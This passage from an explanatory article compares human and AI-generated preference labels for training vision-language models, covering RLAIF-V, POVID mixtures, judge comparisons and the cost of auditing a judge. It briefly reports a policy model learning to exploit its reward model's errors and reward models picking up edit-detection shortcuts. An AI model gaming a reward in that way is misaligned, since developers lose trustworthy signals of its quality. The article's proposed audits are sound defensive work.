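An experiment by Amirloo and colleagues also suggests that the results depend on the answers rather than on who labels them. They kept the RLHF-V prompts, but LLaVA 1.6-7B wrote new answers during training and LLaVA 1.6-34B chose between them. The hallucination grade was 3.27, nearly the same as with the human corrections (3.26). Scores were higher than with the human corrections on LLaVA-Bench (79.7 compared with 70.6) and MM-Vet (41.0 compared with 37.2), although the untrained model scored higher than either on MM-Vet.

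On held-out RLHF-V pairs, the 34B judge preferred the human-corrected answer 94% of the time, so using it to relabel the human dataset would have changed very few labels. Most of the nine-point difference on LLaVA-Bench must therefore come from something other than the labels, probably the new answers.

On-policy data has its own weakness, since choosing between two answers can't correct a mistake that both contain. The text-only evidence is also mixed. Sharma and colleagues got better results when the teacher wrote one answer in each pair than when the policy wrote both. But they had already fine-tuned the policy on that teacher's answers, so the teacher's style was familiar.

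*SIMPLEMIX* (2025), another text study, reports that on-policy data mainly helps on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. The large drop in hallucinations in RLAIF-V fits this pattern, but the results with LLaVA 1.6-7B don't, because the biggest gain there was in open-ended conversation. Perhaps the conversation score had more to recover because the human corrections had lowered it so much.

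### One AI labeler against another

Yu and colleagues also compared their RLAIF-V labels with the same amount of VLFeedback data. LLaVA 1.5 7B named an absent object in 20.6% of its descriptions after training on RLAIF-V, compared with 37.9% after VLFeedback. Its accuracy on AMBER rose to 80.5% with RLAIF-V and fell to 72.8% with VLFeedback.

This doesn't show that the open 34B labeler was better than GPT-4V. Other models wrote most of the VLFeedback answers, and GPT-4V also rated helpfulness and ethics, which neither test measures. A fair test would have GPT-4V check the claims in the policy's own answers.

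The same experiments show that on-policy answers are not enough without good labels. When the 34B model graded the policy's answers as a whole, the rate was 53.1%, much worse than with VLFeedback, which has better labels but on other models' answers.

Xiong and colleagues came closer to isolating the judge's effect. They trained LLaVA-OneVision on its own answers and changed only the model that scored them, using either their LLaVA-Critic or the reward model from LLaVA-RLHF. LLaVA-Critic gave better results on five of six benchmarks with the 7B policy and on all six with the 72B policy.

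However, LLaVA-Critic was also trained on human labels, including some from LLaVA-RLHF, the dataset behind the rival reward model. It also builds on a newer and stronger model. The comparison helps in choosing a judge, because it shows that a modern judge with more varied training is more useful than a 2023 reward model, but it can't show whether the AI labels made the difference.

Later comparisons have similar problems. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 test of self-improvement, for instance, the human-labeled pairs had an advantage because they included answers from much stronger models.

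### Combining sources

Combining human and AI labels might work better than using either alone if people and models make different mistakes. Lee and colleagues tried this with their text model and saw no improvement over human labels alone, though they think other ways of combining the labels might work. The two kinds of label had worked about equally well separately, so neither may have added much to the other.

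Yu and colleagues had more success with images. Adding either the human corrections from RLHF-V or the automatically built pairs from HA-DPO to the RLAIF-V data reduced object hallucinations further. In the earlier experiment, replacing the policy's own chosen answers with human-corrected ones made the result much worse, so human corrections seem more useful as extra pairs than as replacements. The gain from adding pairs could, however, come from the larger amount of data rather than its variety, which could be tested by adding the same number of ordinary RLAIF-V pairs instead.

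Amirloo and colleagues tested mixtures by drawing half of the training pairs from a fixed dataset and half from the policy's new answers, as judged by the 34B model. With POVID, the two sources had different strengths:

| Training data | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | Hallucination grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID pairs | 88.1 | 78.6 | 3.07 |
| The policy's own answers, judged | 86.5 | 82.6 | 2.94 |
| Half of each | 88.0 | 82.8 | 3.10 |

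The mixture kept nearly all of the benefit of both. The mixture with RLHF-V didn't help: its LLaVA-Bench score was 78.5 and its hallucination grade 3.16, both slightly below the results with the policy's own answers alone. The human corrections had no clear advantage to add, because the judged answers had already matched their hallucination grade.

Mixing can also stop a reward model from learning a shortcut. Amirloo and colleagues trained a reward model on RLHF-V, and it picked the better answer in only 12% of POVID pairs. A reward model trained on POVID was right on 24% of RLHF-V pairs. Guessing would have given 50%. Each model had probably learned to recognize edited answers, which are the better ones in RLHF-V and the worse ones in POVID. Training on both datasets raised accuracy on RLHF-V to 76%, but accuracy was only 53% on VLFeedback, which has no edited answers. This supports ByteDance's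 warning about training on planted errors and shows that human corrections can cause the same problem.

Other designs give each source a different job:

- In *Constitutional AI*, a single reward model learned from people's helpfulness labels and a model's harmlessness labels, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) notes. The survey also describes a method that combines answers written by a model with bad examples annotated by people, as a way of dealing with unreliable good examples.
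- *MSRL* (2026) makes up for the shortage of multimodal preferences with text. Its judge first learns to reason about text-only preferences, which are plentiful, then moves on to captions standing in for images, and finally to the images themselves.

### A small human set, a judge and an audit

Developers can also train a reward model on a small set of human labels and use it to score everything else. LLaVA-RLHF did this in 2023, and its policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors, which is a good reason to keep checking the reward model during training.

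Such checks would be affordable at the rates assumed earlier. Suppose people compare 5,000 pairs of the policy's answers at 30 cents each. The developer uses 4,000 pairs to train the judge and 1,000 to test it. The judge then labels 100,000 items in each of four rounds, at the 460 dollars estimated for a proprietary model, and people check 500 new pairs per round.

| Work | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|
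| 5,000 human comparisons | 1,500 |
| Judge's labels, four rounds | 1,840 |
| Human checks, four rounds | 600 |
| Total | 3,940 |
| Human comparisons for all four rounds instead | 120,000 |

The total excludes the cost of training the judge and writing the answers. Checking 500 pairs per round is barely enough to detect a fall in the judge's accuracy from 80% to 75%, so a developer who needs to detect smaller changes would have to pay to have more pairs checked.

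The pairs that people check should come from the current policy. A judge can score very well on the kind of pair it was trained on and below chance on another kind, as the reward models for RLHF-V and POVID did. If the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the judge, its new answers will also reveal that flaw. Annotators should label these pairs without seeing the judge's choice.

### Rewards in current models

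Some developers now choose the source of reward by task. In 2025, Apple used a reward model for general helpfulness and fixed rules for mathematics and visual reasoning.

In their 2026 survey of how developers train multimodal models, An and colleagues list on-policy distillation as another option alongside reinforcement learning. The student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model typically scores it token by token. The student therefore gets detailed feedback on its own mistakes, which most models trained on VLFeedback or RLHF-V did not get. The method still needs a stronger teacher, so the objection to distillation also applies to it.

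Franzen's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026) reported that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the highest-scoring open-weight model on one widely used index in September 2026. *深度拆解 MiMo-V2.6*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), describes a single reinforcement learning system that trains the MiMo-V2.6 models on code, vision and safety, with a redesigned reward. A program can test code and check many answers about images, but it can't settle most questions about safety, so such a system probably combines automatic checks with scores from a judge.

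The image comparisons in this section all trained models from 2023 or 2024, which were far weaker than current models. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so choosing between their answers is harder, and the older results may not predict whether people or models would choose better. Researchers outside the large companies could test this by having people and a model label the same pairs of answers from a recent open model, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B. Alibaba has released that model's weights, and it accepts multimodal input, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).
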